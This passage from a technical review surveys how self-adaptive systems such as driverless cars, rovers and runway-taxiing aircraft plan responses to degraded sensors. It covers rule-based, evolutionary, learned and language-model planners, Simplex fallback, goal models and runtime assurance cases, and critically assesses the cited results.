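| Clear the lens | The oracle reports a drop | Blow air across the lens for a second | The warning stops |
| Slow down | The oracle expects missed pedestrians | Limit speed to 30 km/h and leave a larger gap | The car can stop within the range of its radar |
| Hand over | The warning continues and the driver is attentive | Alert the driver, then release the controls | The driver is steering |
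| Stop | The driver doesn't respond | Pull over with hazard lights on | The car is stationary and out of traffic |

After carrying out a tactic, the loop checks whether the tactic had its intended effect. When Sabry and colleagues blew air across a wet lens, their detector still missed the pedestrian in more than half of the frames, so a car that assumed each burst had cleaned the lens would often be wrong. If the warning continues, the planner should try the next tactic.

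### Changing over at a safe moment

Carrying out a tactic can itself cause a failure. Suppose the car replaces its detector while a tracking program is following a cyclist from frame to frame. If the new detector labels its objects differently, the tracker may lose the cyclist just as the car turns across his path. The car can safely make the change when no unfinished operation depends on the part it is replacing.

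Ji Zhang and Betty Cheng, in *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Adaptive Program Semantics* (2006), distinguish three kinds of transition:

- In a one-point adaptation, the old behaviour ends and the new one begins at a single moment. The car could change detectors between two frames, provided that nothing depends on earlier frames.
- In a guided adaptation, the managing system first restricts the old behaviour until the system reaches a safe state, and then switches. Before changing to its rain mode, the car finishes overtaking but doesn't start to overtake again.
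- In an overlap adaptation, the new behaviour starts before the old one stops. The car keeps steering until the driver has hold of the wheel, or it runs two detectors side by side and brakes for anything that either of them finds.

A one-point change is quick but unsuitable for the tracker. A guided change may wait for a safe state that never occurs, for example beside a long line of lorries, so it needs a time limit. An overlap needs enough computing power to run both behaviours and a rule for resolving conflicts between them, such as when the driver brakes while the car is accelerating.

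Zhang and Cheng write these requirements in an extension of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Developers can use it to state that the car must not start overtaking between the request and the switch, then check a model of the software against that statement.

### Planning with fixed rules

The simplest planner is a list of rules in order of priority. Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen (2026), in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry*, wrote one for a small robot that follows a painted line with a single colour and depth camera. In many systems the MAPE-K loop is a separate program, which makes it easier to develop and check on its own. This robot gives up that advantage to save time and computing power, and runs the whole loop within each 50-millisecond control step. Only one rule applies in each step:

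1. If an obstacle is within 1.40 metres, avoid it.
2. Otherwise, if the line is visible, follow it.
3. If the line has been missing for more than 0.6 seconds, search for it.

To search for the line, the robot turns on the spot for up to two seconds and accepts a wider range of colours than usual. This makes false detections more likely, so the robot requires five matching frames in a row before it drives on. If it doesn't find the line, it returns to a place where the line was recently visible and tries again. It stops after three failed attempts.

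The robot recovered in 86.6% of the 119 simulated episodes in which the line disappeared and failed in the other 16. The median recovery time was 3.26 seconds. Recovery may be harder on real floors.

Developers can read and test every rule before release, and the time limits keep a search to about half a minute. Berntzen and colleagues point out that such explicit limits suit formal analysis, although their own work relied on tests. The weakness of a rule list is its size. Ten yes-or-no conditions in a car give 1,024 combinations, and its developers have to make sure the rules give a sensible response in each.

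### Evolutionary search while the system runs

Some systems have too many configurations for anyone to write rules about them. Plato, a tool Ramirez and colleagues introduced in 2009, evolves new configurations for a running network that copies data between remote sites. *Harnessing Evolutionary Computation for the Design and Generation of Adaptive Embedded Controllers* (Byers, 2015) tests it with 26 sites. Each of the 325 possible links between them is either off or uses one of seven protocols, so the number of possible networks has 294 digits.

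The protocols trade safety against bandwidth. One copies every change immediately, so a failure loses nothing, but it uses the most bandwidth. Another sends a batch once a day, which uses about 40% as much bandwidth and puts about 3.2 GB of data at risk. Plato scores a network by a weighted sum of its cost, bandwidth use and data at risk, and lower scores are better. When conditions change, the system can change the weights and evolve a new network.

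A run with 500 candidates and 1,000 generations took about two minutes on a laptop. It was this fast because evaluating a network only requires calculating a few formulas, so the laptop could evaluate about 4,000 networks a second. If each evaluation needed a one-minute driving simulation, the same search would take almost a year.

Byers found that the weights were a poor way to express what an operator wants. He tried many combinations, and the best networks almost always lay at the extreme of at least one measure. The formulas explain why. If all links cost the same and s is the share of links in use, the part of the score that depends on s is

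cost weight × s + ½ × risk weight × (1 − s)

This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end. If the cost weight is more than half the risk weight, the search removes as many links as it can, and if it is less, the search adds as many as it can. No choice of weights makes a moderately priced network the single best one. Byers therefore let operators state target values, such as a cost of 0.5, and scored each network by its distance from those targets. The search then also found networks in the middle of the range.

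A mistake in the score matters more during operation than in testing because the system may adopt the result before anyone has looked at it. Hard limits, such as requiring a second route to every site, would also need a separate check because Byers's formulas don't include them.

### Learned predictors that narrow the options

A computer may have time to check any one option carefully, but not all of them. Weyns and colleagues use a neural network to decide which options to check first. Their system, DLASeR+, manages a simulation of a network of battery-powered sensors on a university campus. It can change each sensor's transmission power and the routes that data take to the central receiver. The larger of two versions has 37 sensors and 4,096 possible configurations.

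The careful check is statistical model checking, which simulates a model of the network many times to estimate packet loss (the share of messages that never arrive), delay and energy use. In each cycle, the neural network predicts which configurations will meet the goals and ranks them. The model checker then checks them in that order until one passes. DLASeR+ also checks a further 5% of all configurations to give the neural network new examples to learn from.

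When the goals were to limit packet loss and delay and minimize energy use, analysis and learning took about 37 seconds per cycle, 94.5% less than checking everything. That implies the full check took about 11 minutes. Median energy use rose only from 66.15 to 66.18 coulombs.

The neural network ranked configurations poorly by energy use, with a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect. The energy result was still good, probably because many configurations use almost the same amount. When the aim was to minimise packet loss instead, median packet loss rose from 6.33% to 6.95%. These are medians over 230 cycles, so individual cycles may have been worse.

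The predictor may discard the best option before the model checker runs, and the model checker evaluates only the options that remain. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making*, measured the effect on a similar network with 4,096 configurations and a simpler predictor. The chosen configuration's packet loss differed from that of the best available configuration by 2.1 percentage points on average and by 10.4 in the worst cycle.

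They also derived a theoretical limit on the error. The probability that the limit holds depends partly on whether at least one nearly optimal option gets past the predictor. If there are n such options and each has a chance p of getting through, that probability is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 25 nearly optimal options and p = 10%, the probability is about 93%. With only five, it falls to 41%, so narrowing the options is riskiest when few of them are good. The limit itself is so loose that a developer could promise little based on it. If the predictor trained on every configuration in the first 30 cycles, the formula would allow an error of more than 30 percentage points, about three times the worst one measured.

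### Language models as planners

A large language model can read a written description of a situation and propose a response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, list possible uses in every part of the loop. A model could turn system logs into structured data for the monitor, suggest starting points for a search, discuss a plan with other models in different roles, or explain a decision to a human supervisor. They found few papers on the subject in the main self-adaptive systems conferences and journals and drew largely on neighbouring fields, so many of these uses are not established methods.

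Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, let a language model plan for SWIM, a simulated web service. SWIM can run up to three servers, and it can leave optional content out of its pages to answer faster. Planning works as follows:

1. The language model receives recent measurements and looks up what happened in similar situations.
2. It tests a possible action on a statistical model of the service and then proposes one.
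3. A verifier rejects any action that breaks a fixed limit, such as starting a fourth server.
4. If response time rises above 0.75 seconds, a simple rule acts without waiting for the language model. It starts another server if one is available and otherwise reduces the optional content.

A second language model reviews past decisions and edits the first one's instructions and thresholds. For example, if emergencies usually follow once the servers are 80% busy, it might lower the danger threshold from 90% to 80%.

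The table compares POLARIS with one of SWIM's built-in rule sets and with PLA and CobRA, two methods that plan ahead using mathematical models. Utility is a combined score, and higher is better.

| Planner | Late responses | Average servers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rules | 28.8% | 2.45 | 2,647 |
| PLA | 0.6% | 2.80 | 5,306 |
| CobRA | 3.3% | 3.00 | 5,378 |
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 6.2% | 2.82 | 5,445 |
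| POLARIS with GPT-OSS 20B | 5.4% | 2.77 | 5,406 |
| POLARIS with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.0% | 2.70 | 5,294 |
| POLARIS with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 2.56 | 5,093 |

POLARIS outperformed the built-in rules with fewer late responses. Pandey and colleagues conclude that it did so against the existing methods in general, but their results don't show this for the planning methods, PLA and CobRA. Two of the four POLARIS versions scored below both, the best beat CobRA by only 1.3%, and all four had more late responses than either. The figures for PLA and CobRA come from another study, so a difference of 1% or 2% may reflect differences in set-up. The better argument for POLARIS is that developers write instructions, limits and a few rules instead of a mathematical model, although the experiment doesn't measure how much work this saves.

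Removing the simple emergency rule more than doubled late responses, from 5.7% to 12.0%, in a version of POLARIS that automatically supplied the model with past data and predictions. Removing the second language model from the full Gemini Flash version raised late responses from 6.0% to 18.2%.

A decision took about 7.6 seconds on average. That is acceptable for a web service whose new servers need 60 seconds to start, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 105 metres in 7.6 seconds. Newer or smaller models may be faster, but a car would still need a rule for what to do until the decision arrives.

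Such a planner is hard to check beforehand, partly because the second model keeps editing the planner's instructions, so the planner in operation eventually differs from the one developers tested. Li and colleagues list another use for a language model that avoids this problem. Before release, it can translate written requirements into a formal model, which engineers can correct and an ordinary planner can then use.

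### Speed, predictability and advance checks

| Way of planning | Time per decision | Same situation, same plan? | What developers can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (Berntzen and colleagues) | Under 0.05 s | Yes, if the stored data are also the same | Every rule and time limit |
| Evolutionary search (Byers) | About 2 minutes | Only with the same random numbers | The scoring formula, but not the resulting network |
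| Learned predictor with model checker (Weyns and colleagues) | About 37 s | Not necessarily, because the predictor keeps learning | The model of the network and the goals |
| Language model (Pandey and colleagues) | About 7.6 s | Not guaranteed | The emergency rule and the verifier's limits |

The times come from different tasks and computers, so they don't show which method is fastest on the same problem. But only the fixed rules are fast enough to make a car brake. A slower planner could still decide what the car does next, such as whether to wait for the rain to stop or take another route.

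### Switching to another learned model

If the current detector is unsuitable for rain, the car can switch to one that developers retrained on rainy images. SWITCH is a test system for this kind of adaptation. It processes images with one of several detectors, which differ in speed and quality, and a planner decides when to change. Pandey and colleagues ran POLARIS on it with 500 photographs from the COCO collection and compared it with AdaMLS, an earlier method:

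| Measure | AdaMLS | POLARIS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.729 | 0.688 |
| Median response time | 0.132 s | 0.096 s |
| Processor use | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Number of switches | 865 | 112 |

POLARIS was faster and switched far less often, but mean confidence fell by about 6%. Mean confidence does not account for people the system failed to detect. COCO's photographs are labelled, so the evaluation could have compared recall, which would have been more relevant to safety.

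Switching works only if the detectors fail on different images. A second detector may recognise a cyclist blurred by a raindrop, but if the drop hides him completely, every detector that uses the same camera will miss him. Spare detectors also take up memory, and loading one only when the rain starts delays the switch.

### Falling back to a simple verified controller

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha describes the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system most of the time because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A decision program monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Engineers therefore don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose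 backup flight controller uses the older, well-tested control laws of the 747.

For a car whose simple controller only brakes in a straight line, the complex controller may stay in charge while

d > v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v is the speed, t is the time until the next check and a is the deceleration under braking. If the car travels at 14 metres per second, checks every 0.1 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 13.65 metres. When the obstacle is 15 metres away, the neural network keeps control. At the next check it is 13.6 metres away, so the simple controller takes over and stops the car with more than a metre to spare. On a wet road with half the grip, the limit rises to 25.9 metres, and a program that still used the dry-road value would switch much too late.

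This arrangement can fail if the decision program gets d from the same camera as the neural network. A raindrop on the camera could then hide a pedestrian from both, and the proof about braking would not protect the pedestrian. The distance has to come from a sensor that rain affects differently, such as radar. Stopping is also unsafe in some places, such as a level crossing, where the fallback should move the vehicle off the tracks first.

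A system that switches to a fallback controller needs a separate rule for when to switch back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan and colleagues, 2020) returns control to a neural network when conditions are safe enough, and trains the network further after the fallback takes over.

### Choosing from an evolved repertoire

Plato searches after conditions have changed. Developers can also run the slow search before release and store many good solutions for the system to choose from. Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret did this for a six-legged robot in *Robots that can Adapt like Animals* (2015). They ran MAP-Elites, the grid-based search, on a simulation of the undamaged robot and sorted the gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five levels for each leg, the grid had 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them.

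The researchers then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. It found a new gait by trial and error:

1. It chose a gait with a high predicted speed, allowing for the uncertainty of the prediction.
2. It walked that way for a few seconds and measured its speed.
3. It adjusted the predictions for similar gaits. If one that relied heavily on the missing leg went badly, the others like it also moved down the list.
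4. It stopped once a tested gait reached at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The robot took less than two minutes to find a working gait after each of five kinds of damage. It did so without identifying the damage, and nobody had to simulate a missing leg beforehand. A repertoire can therefore help with conditions that developers did not foresee, provided at least one stored solution still works.

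Trial and error is acceptable only when a failed trial does little harm. A small robot that stumbles can try again, but a car can't test several ways of braking in front of a pedestrian.

Later work made the method less dependent on laboratory conditions. In the 2015 experiment, the robot started each trial afresh. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) lets a damaged robot learn while it walks towards a series of targets, accounting for obstacles. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-Based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2020) gives the robot several repertoires, each evolved for a different situation, such as a damaged leg or a slippery floor. The robot uses the one that best predicts its recent movements. This can save trials, but it helps most when developers have simulated a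 situation close to the real one.

### Reacting too late

Every step of the loop adds delay. Suppose a car spends 0.1 seconds waiting for three alarms in a row. If planning takes another 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, the car travels 5.6 metres at 14 metres a second before it starts to slow. If the response is to hand over to a driver who needs five seconds to take control, the car travels 70 metres in that time.

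A planner can allow for these delays by acting before the problem occurs. In the SWIM results, the two built-in sets of rules produced 29% and 35% late responses, compared with 0.6% for PLA, which accounts for how long each change takes. A rule that starts a server only when visitors are already waiting makes them wait another minute. A car could also slow down when the first drops fall instead of waiting until a drop hides part of the road, but it would sometimes slow down for a shower that never becomes heavy enough to matter.

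### Switching back and forth

Suppose the car enters rain mode when the alarm score rises above 0.5 and leaves it when the score falls below 0.5. If the scores in four successive frames are 0.48, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53, the mode changes with every frame. The car may then brake and accelerate repeatedly, and each mode change carries the risks of a transition.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. If the car enters rain mode above 0.6 and leaves it below 0.4, these four scores cause no change. Berntzen and colleagues' robot starts avoiding an obstacle at 1.40 metres and resumes normal line following only when clearance exceeds 1.65 metres. It also keeps its relaxed colour settings for 0.8 seconds after finding the line, so that it doesn't immediately lose the line again.

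Hysteresis can fail if the response changes the measurement that triggered it. If slowing down reduces motion blur and lowers the alarm score from 0.65 to 0.35, the car leaves rain mode and speeds up, and the score rises again. One remedy is to make the gap between the thresholds larger than the effect of the response. Another is to keep the car in rain mode for a minimum time or until a separate rain sensor is dry. All these remedies keep the car slow for longer than necessary after some showers.

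### Many machines falling back at once

A fallback that works for one car may not work for a whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each need a remote operator for two minutes once every ten hours on average. That makes 100 calls and 200 minutes of work an hour, which ten operators can handle. If a storm then makes all 1,000 cars ask for help at about the same time, there are 2,000 minutes of work, and the last car waits more than three hours. If the cars stop in their lanes while they wait, they also block each other and the emergency services.

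The calculation for normal operation assumes that cars need help independently of one another. Weather breaks this assumption because it affects every car in the area, and cars with identical software respond in the same way. Testing cars one at a time can't reveal the problem because each car would reach an operator immediately.

Developers can reduce the risk by giving each car a fallback that needs no operator, such as parking in the next free space. However, the cars also share parking spaces, and the first few dozen may fill them. An operator could send one instruction to a whole group of cars, or withdraw some of them when forecasters expect a storm. To find out whether these measures are enough, developers have to simulate the whole fleet with the same condition affecting every car.

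## Checking requirements and safety arguments while the system runs

A control loop can detect that a car needs to adapt only if the car's requirements are in a form that software can evaluate. Goal models break down vague requirements, such as "drive safely in the rain", into ones specific enough to compare with sensor readings, such as "stay at least a metre from every object".

### Turning a requirement into a number

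A goal model is a tree with the system's main requirement at the top. Goals split into sub-goals, joined by AND if the system has to meet all of them or by OR if one is enough. The goals at the bottom are narrow enough to assign to a single component, such as the brakes. Langford uses KAOS, an established notation for these trees. KAOS also includes obstacles, which are events that threaten a goal, and developers can attach a resolution to each one. For example, the resolution for a drop that blinds the camera could be "stop the car", a goal that applies only while the drop is there.

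A utility function uses measurements to calculate how well the system meets a goal, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). In a strict model the value can only be 0 or 1, so a tyre slightly below its target pressure counts the same as a flat one. RELAX, a requirements language from Jon Whittle and colleagues, lets developers state which goals the system may meet partly and why, while requirements that must always hold stay strict. In one of Langford's examples, a vehicle must detect obstacles within 10 metres. The relaxed version requires detection "as close as possible to" 10 metres when the vehicle is moving slowly. The developer also names the uncertain condition (the obstacle's location), the component that measures it and the relation between the two.

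For a relaxed goal where more is better, the utility is

u = (measured value − lowest acceptable value) ÷ (desired value − lowest acceptable value)

with results below 0 set to 0 and those above 1 set to 1. An AND goal takes the lowest value among its sub-goals and an OR goal takes the highest. A threshold, often 0.5, then turns the result into a yes or no.

Here is an invented tree for a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The car should detect obstacles 10 metres away, by camera or radar, and be able to brake at 8 metres per second squared. The lowest acceptable values are 5 metres for detection and 4 metres per second squared for braking.

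| Goal | Reading | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detects obstacles at 10 m | 6 m | 0 | 0.2 |
| Radar detects obstacles at 10 m | 9 m | 0 | 0.8 |
| Camera OR radar detects them | | 0 | 0.8 |
| Brakes reach 8 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² | 0 | 0.9 |
| Detection AND braking | | 0 | 0.8 |

The strict tree triggers an unnecessary adaptation. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car needs only 7.6 metres to stop, and the radar detects obstacles at 9 metres. The relaxed tree avoids this adaptation. Its value of 0.8 means that the worse of the two readings is 80% of the way from the lowest acceptable value to the desired one, not that the car has an 80% chance of stopping in time.

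### How MoDALAS connects the oracle to the goals

The camera's reading in this tree is the hardest to obtain on the road. Langford's MoDALAS framework replaces it with a behaviour oracle's prediction of how far recall has fallen, which the goal model treats like any other sensor reading. For a small rover with an object detector, Langford defines three categories:

| Category | Expected fall in recall | What the rover must do |
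|---|---|---|
| Little impact | Under 5% | Keep to its normal limits |
| Degraded | 5% to 10% | Stay at least 1.0 m from objects and drive at 0.2 m/s or less |
| Compromised | 10% or more | Stop |

The last two categories are obstacles in the goal model, and the required actions are their resolutions. While the rover runs, the software works as follows:

1. The oracle assigns each camera image to a category.
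2. When the category or another monitored value changes, the analyser puts the latest readings into a logical formula that it has built from the goal tree.
3. If the formula is false, the analyser looks for a tactic whose condition matches the unmet goals. For a degraded detector, this is the tactic for a cautious mode.
4. The planner translates the tactic into settings for this particular rover, such as a lower maximum speed in its route-planning software, and the executor applies them.
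5. When the oracle reports little impact again, the software restores the old settings.

A developer can state requirements for a neural network and for tyre pressure in the same goal model, and the tactic specifies the goals it is meant to restore. But the formula assumes the oracle's category is correct, so a satisfied goal model shows only that the requirements hold if the oracle is right. In Langford's tests on simulated weather, Enlil's oracles often chose the wrong category.

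### The rover demonstration

Langford built a MoDALAS prototype for EvoRally, the one-fifth-scale vehicle whose throttle he had tuned earlier. Its software consists of more than 30 programs that exchange messages on over 200 channels. He describes three scenarios on a construction site.

In the first, a lorry raises a cloud of dust near a worker. The oracle reports that the detector is degraded, and the rover slows down and keeps a greater distance until the dust settles. In the second, sunlight reflected from a parked vehicle blinds the cameras, and the rover stops. It drives on once the glare has gone, for example because the sun or a cloud has moved. That may take a long time, although moving a metre to one side might have been enough. Stopping resolves the obstacle in the goal model, but the resolution includes no way to get the rover moving again.

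The third scenario compares a strict and a relaxed goal model on a single set of readings. The relaxed model accepts a friction reading down to 1.5 newtons instead of the desired 2, and a tyre pressure within 14 kilopascals of 221. These are the main results:

| Part of the model | Reading | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector degraded or compromised | Little impact | 0 | 0 |
| Rover stops | Moving at 0.1 m/s | 0 | 0 |
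| Enough friction | 1.9 N | 0 | 0.799 |
| Correct tyre pressure | 31.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Whole model, before the threshold | | 0 | 0.799 |
| Whole model, final result | | Not met | Met |

The zero for stopping has no effect, because the rover must stop only if its detector is compromised. The strict model fails over two small deviations and would trigger a response such as calling a supervisor. In the relaxed model, the friction score is (1.9 − 1.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which the table shows as 0.799. This is the lowest of the scores that count, and it is above the threshold of 0.5.

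The pressure score of 0.95 makes sense only if the reading is in pounds per square inch. A reading of 31.9 kilopascals would be far below the lower limit of 207 and score 0. In pounds per square inch, the desired pressure is about 32 and the tolerance about 2, so a reading of 31.9 scores exactly 0.95. Probably the software used those units, and the limits were converted to kilopascals for the text but the reading was not. In MoDALAS, a person has to link every variable in the goal model to a sensor by hand, and mixing up units at that step could stop a healthy rover or let one with a flat tyre drive on.

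The demonstration shows that an oracle, a goal model and a set of tactics can work together on a real robot's software, but not that they make the rover safer. Langford does not report how many times he ran each scenario, how often the rover stopped unnecessarily, or how it performed without MoDALAS. The third scenario checks the arithmetic of relaxation on readings he considers harmless. A stronger test would drive the rover through many dust clouds with and without MoDALAS, and count collisions, near misses and unnecessary stops.

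### Anunnaki: oracles and models as separate services

Retraining one network for every new condition makes it laborious to maintain, because retraining it for frost may change how it handles rain, and developers then have to test everything again. Langford's Anunnaki framework divides the work among microservices, small programs that run independently and exchange messages in a common format. One service uses Enlil to build behaviour oracles, and another uses Enki to produce more robust versions of the learned component. Utu, a group of services, evaluates the goal models and assurance cases and controls the system.

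Each oracle runs alongside the vehicle's own software and receives the same sensor data. A developer can add a frost oracle without changing the rain oracle or the detector. Unlike MoDALAS, Utu doesn't depend on the internal workings of the system it manages, so a team could reuse it on a different robot. Langford demonstrates the framework on a rover with a camera-based obstacle detector.

Using separate services also creates problems. If the frost oracle crashes, it sends no warnings, and the system must not treat the lack of warnings as a sign that the lens is clear. Two oracles may also give conflicting results for the same image, and both may be unreliable when rain falls on a frosted lens if each was trained on only one condition. Developers can replace the services one at a time, but they still have to test the combinations.

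### Assurance cases that software can evaluate

A goal model describes what a system must do, and an assurance case is an argument that the system does it. Engineers start with a claim, such as "the rover can patrol its environment", divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence, such as test results. They often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which also has symbols for the assumptions and the strategy behind each step. Regulators have accepted such arguments for new kinds of aircraft operation before detailed rules existed.

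Most assurance cases are documents that engineers finish before the system goes into service. If the rover's lidar, a laser distance sensor, later fails, an argument that relies on it no longer holds, but the document stays the same. AC-ROS, which Langford developed with Cheng and others, evaluates the argument while the robot runs. It works with ROS, a widely used software platform for robots, and replaces some of the written evidence with utility functions.

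The main claim for a patrolling rover is that it visits every waypoint on time, avoids collisions and keeps enough power. The evidence for timely visits is a function that checks when the rover last visited each waypoint. AC-ROS evaluates all the functions periodically and whenever one reports a violation, then works up the tree to check whether the main claim still holds.

The argument can contain alternative branches. One branch of the rover's case covers safe navigation with all its sensors, and another covers safe navigation with only some of them. If the lidar fails, the first branch no longer holds, but the second may still support the main claim after the rover changes its settings. AC-ROS then looks for a prepared tactic that makes the second branch true.

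ENTRUST, an earlier framework by Radu Calinescu and colleagues, also uses GSN arguments in a control loop, but it checks a probabilistic model of the system instead of live readings. If the model is accurate, it can estimate whether a configuration will meet the requirements before the system adopts it. Live readings don't depend on the model's accuracy, but they show only how the current configuration is performing.

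Neither method checks whether the argument is complete. The rover's case assumes that the rover can reach every waypoint. If a parked lorry blocks one, AC-ROS will report a missed deadline but won't evaluate the assumption that failed. If nobody wrote a claim about dirt on the lens, every function can return 1 while the rover drives with its view partly blocked. Langford also assumes that developers have prepared a tactic for every combination of violations, and he gives no figures on how well AC-ROS chooses among these tactics.

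### When the argument has to change too

An adaptation that restores one requirement can violate another. Suppose a car with a wet camera starts using images from a roadside camera over a wireless link. It can detect pedestrians again, but its security case may rest on the claim that no outside data can affect the brakes. Researchers at the University of Tulsa, working with Cheng and others, propose a second control loop for this problem, called MAPE-SAC. It follows the same four steps as MAPE-K, but monitors and changes the system's security assurance cases instead of the system itself.

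The two loops trigger each other. When MAPE-K changes the car, MAPE-SAC assesses how the change affects security and updates the argument. Too high a risk can trigger a further adaptation, such as accepting only roadside images with a valid digital signature. The Tulsa group's description of the design includes no measurements, so it is unclear how quickly the loops settle, or whether they could keep undoing each other's changes.

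Letting software edit a safety or security argument is also risky, because the easiest way to make the argument fit the system again is to weaken its claim. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) would change the written argument only between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people. During a mission, they want the system to calculate a number it can act on.

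### A probability for an aircraft on the runway

The example is an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the centre line and the error in the aircraft's heading. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centre line, a limit that came from professional pilots.

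Asaadi and colleagues calculate the probability of this claim with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. It divides the possible distances from the centre line into nine ranges, seven of them within the 2-metre limit:

1. A set of 280 decision trees estimates from the current image how likely each range is.
2. The model combines this with its previous result and with the neural network's last estimates, which determined how the controller steered.
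3. If a separate check finds that the image is unusual, the model relies on it less.
4. The model adds up the probabilities of the seven ranges within the limit.
5. It repeats the calculation for the next two seconds without new images, so that the aircraft can react before it drifts too far.

In one simulated run, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within the limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system uses the result to decide whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or stop.

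The researchers tested the model by comparing it with the neural network's own estimates in simulated conditions that neither had been trained on. "Inside" is the share of cases within 2 metres that each identified correctly, and "outside" is the share of cases beyond 2 metres that each identified correctly. The network in the first three rows was trained on clear and overcast afternoons, and the one in the last two rows was trained on clear mornings and afternoons.

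| Test conditions | Network, inside | Network, outside | Model, inside | Model, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |

Under an overcast sky at 12:15, the neural network estimated that the aircraft was within the limit in almost every case, including 99% of the cases where it was outside the limit. A goal model that used these estimates as readings would have shown the requirement as met nearly all the time. The probability model detected nearly all the cases where the aircraft was outside the limit, but it also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was within it.

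The perfect scores warrant some caution. Asaadi and colleagues do not state how many test images showed the aircraft outside the limit, and they describe their validation as not exhaustive. They built the probability model using about 37,000 images from the same simulator, so the results are not evidence of performance on a real runway.

An earlier paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019), puts a probability on the error of the neural network alone. About 68% of the actual errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 91% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected of a normal distribution. The model's predicted uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and evening conditions, which weren't in its training data, and this rise could serve as a warning. But an accurate distance estimate doesn't keep the aircraft on the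 runway if the controller steers badly, so the probability for the whole system is more useful.

### Limits that people choose

People choose the limits, however precise the calculation is. Asaadi and colleagues used their industrial partners' engineering judgment to set the 30% threshold, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often. A fairly high threshold is easier to defend here because being 2 metres off the centre line isn't yet an accident.

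How the model divides distance into ranges matters as much as the threshold. Asaadi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model's probabilities become uniform when it receives data unlike those it was built from. If all nine ranges are then equally likely, the two outside the limit have a combined probability of 2/9, or 22%. That is below the 30% threshold, so the claim would still hold when the model has the least information about the aircraft's position. Splitting each outer range in two would raise the figure to 4/11, or 36%, and the same rule would reject the claim. Developers can find such cases before release by feeding the model useless data and checking that the system stops.

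When limits are written down, other people can inspect them. Langford's printed formula for the rover sets a minimum distance of 0.5 metres and a top speed of 0.4 metres a second when a pedestrian is in view. When no pedestrian is in view, it sets a minimum distance of 0.8 metres and a top speed of 0.3 metres a second. The two sets of limits look swapped. A monitor would apply them as written and report that the rover meets its requirements even while it passes people too closely. A reader can notice the mistake within a minute, which would be much harder if the rule were encoded in a neural network's weights.

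Simulation can help choose the numbers. Langford cites work by Erik Fredericks, Ramirez and others on relaxing goal models automatically, and a proposal by Emmanuel Letier and colleagues to calculate the consequences of uncertain quantities by simulating many random cases. For the rover, simulation could help replace a fixed friction limit with one based on stopping distance, which affects whether the rover hits a pedestrian in its path. Someone still has to decide what risk of a collision is acceptable.

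### Relaxed goals that are safe only one at a time

A relaxed goal accepts a deviation because it is harmless while everything else works normally. In the invented tree for the car at 10 metres a second, detection at 8 metres instead of 10 scores 0.6, and so does braking at 6.4 metres per second squared instead of 8. The table includes the 0.1-second delay:

| Obstacle detected at | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Score | Result |
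|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m/s² | 7.3 m | 1.0 | Stops in time |
| 8 m | 8 m/s² | 7.3 m | 0.6 | Stops in time |
| 10 m | 6.4 m/s² | 8.8 m | 0.6 | Stops in time |
| 8 m | 6.4 m/s² | 8.8 m | 0.6 | Hits the obstacle |

An AND goal takes the lowest value, so two deviations get the same score as one. With a threshold of 0.5, the car meets its requirements in all four rows, according to the goal model. Rain can cause both deviations in the last row, because it shortens the camera's detection distance and makes the road slippery at the same time.

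Multiplying the scores would give 0.36 in the last row and raise an alarm, but it would also raise one for two unrelated deviations, such as a slightly low battery and a slightly late arrival at a waypoint. For this car, the better fix is to add a strict goal that the detection distance must exceed the stopping distance. This works because the physics of braking is well known. Such a goal is much harder to write for the effect of dust on a detector already impaired by low sun.

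Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. If two requirements each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that both hold can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and it is 81% if they are independent. A joint model like the one for the aircraft can represent dependence, but only between the quantities its developers included.

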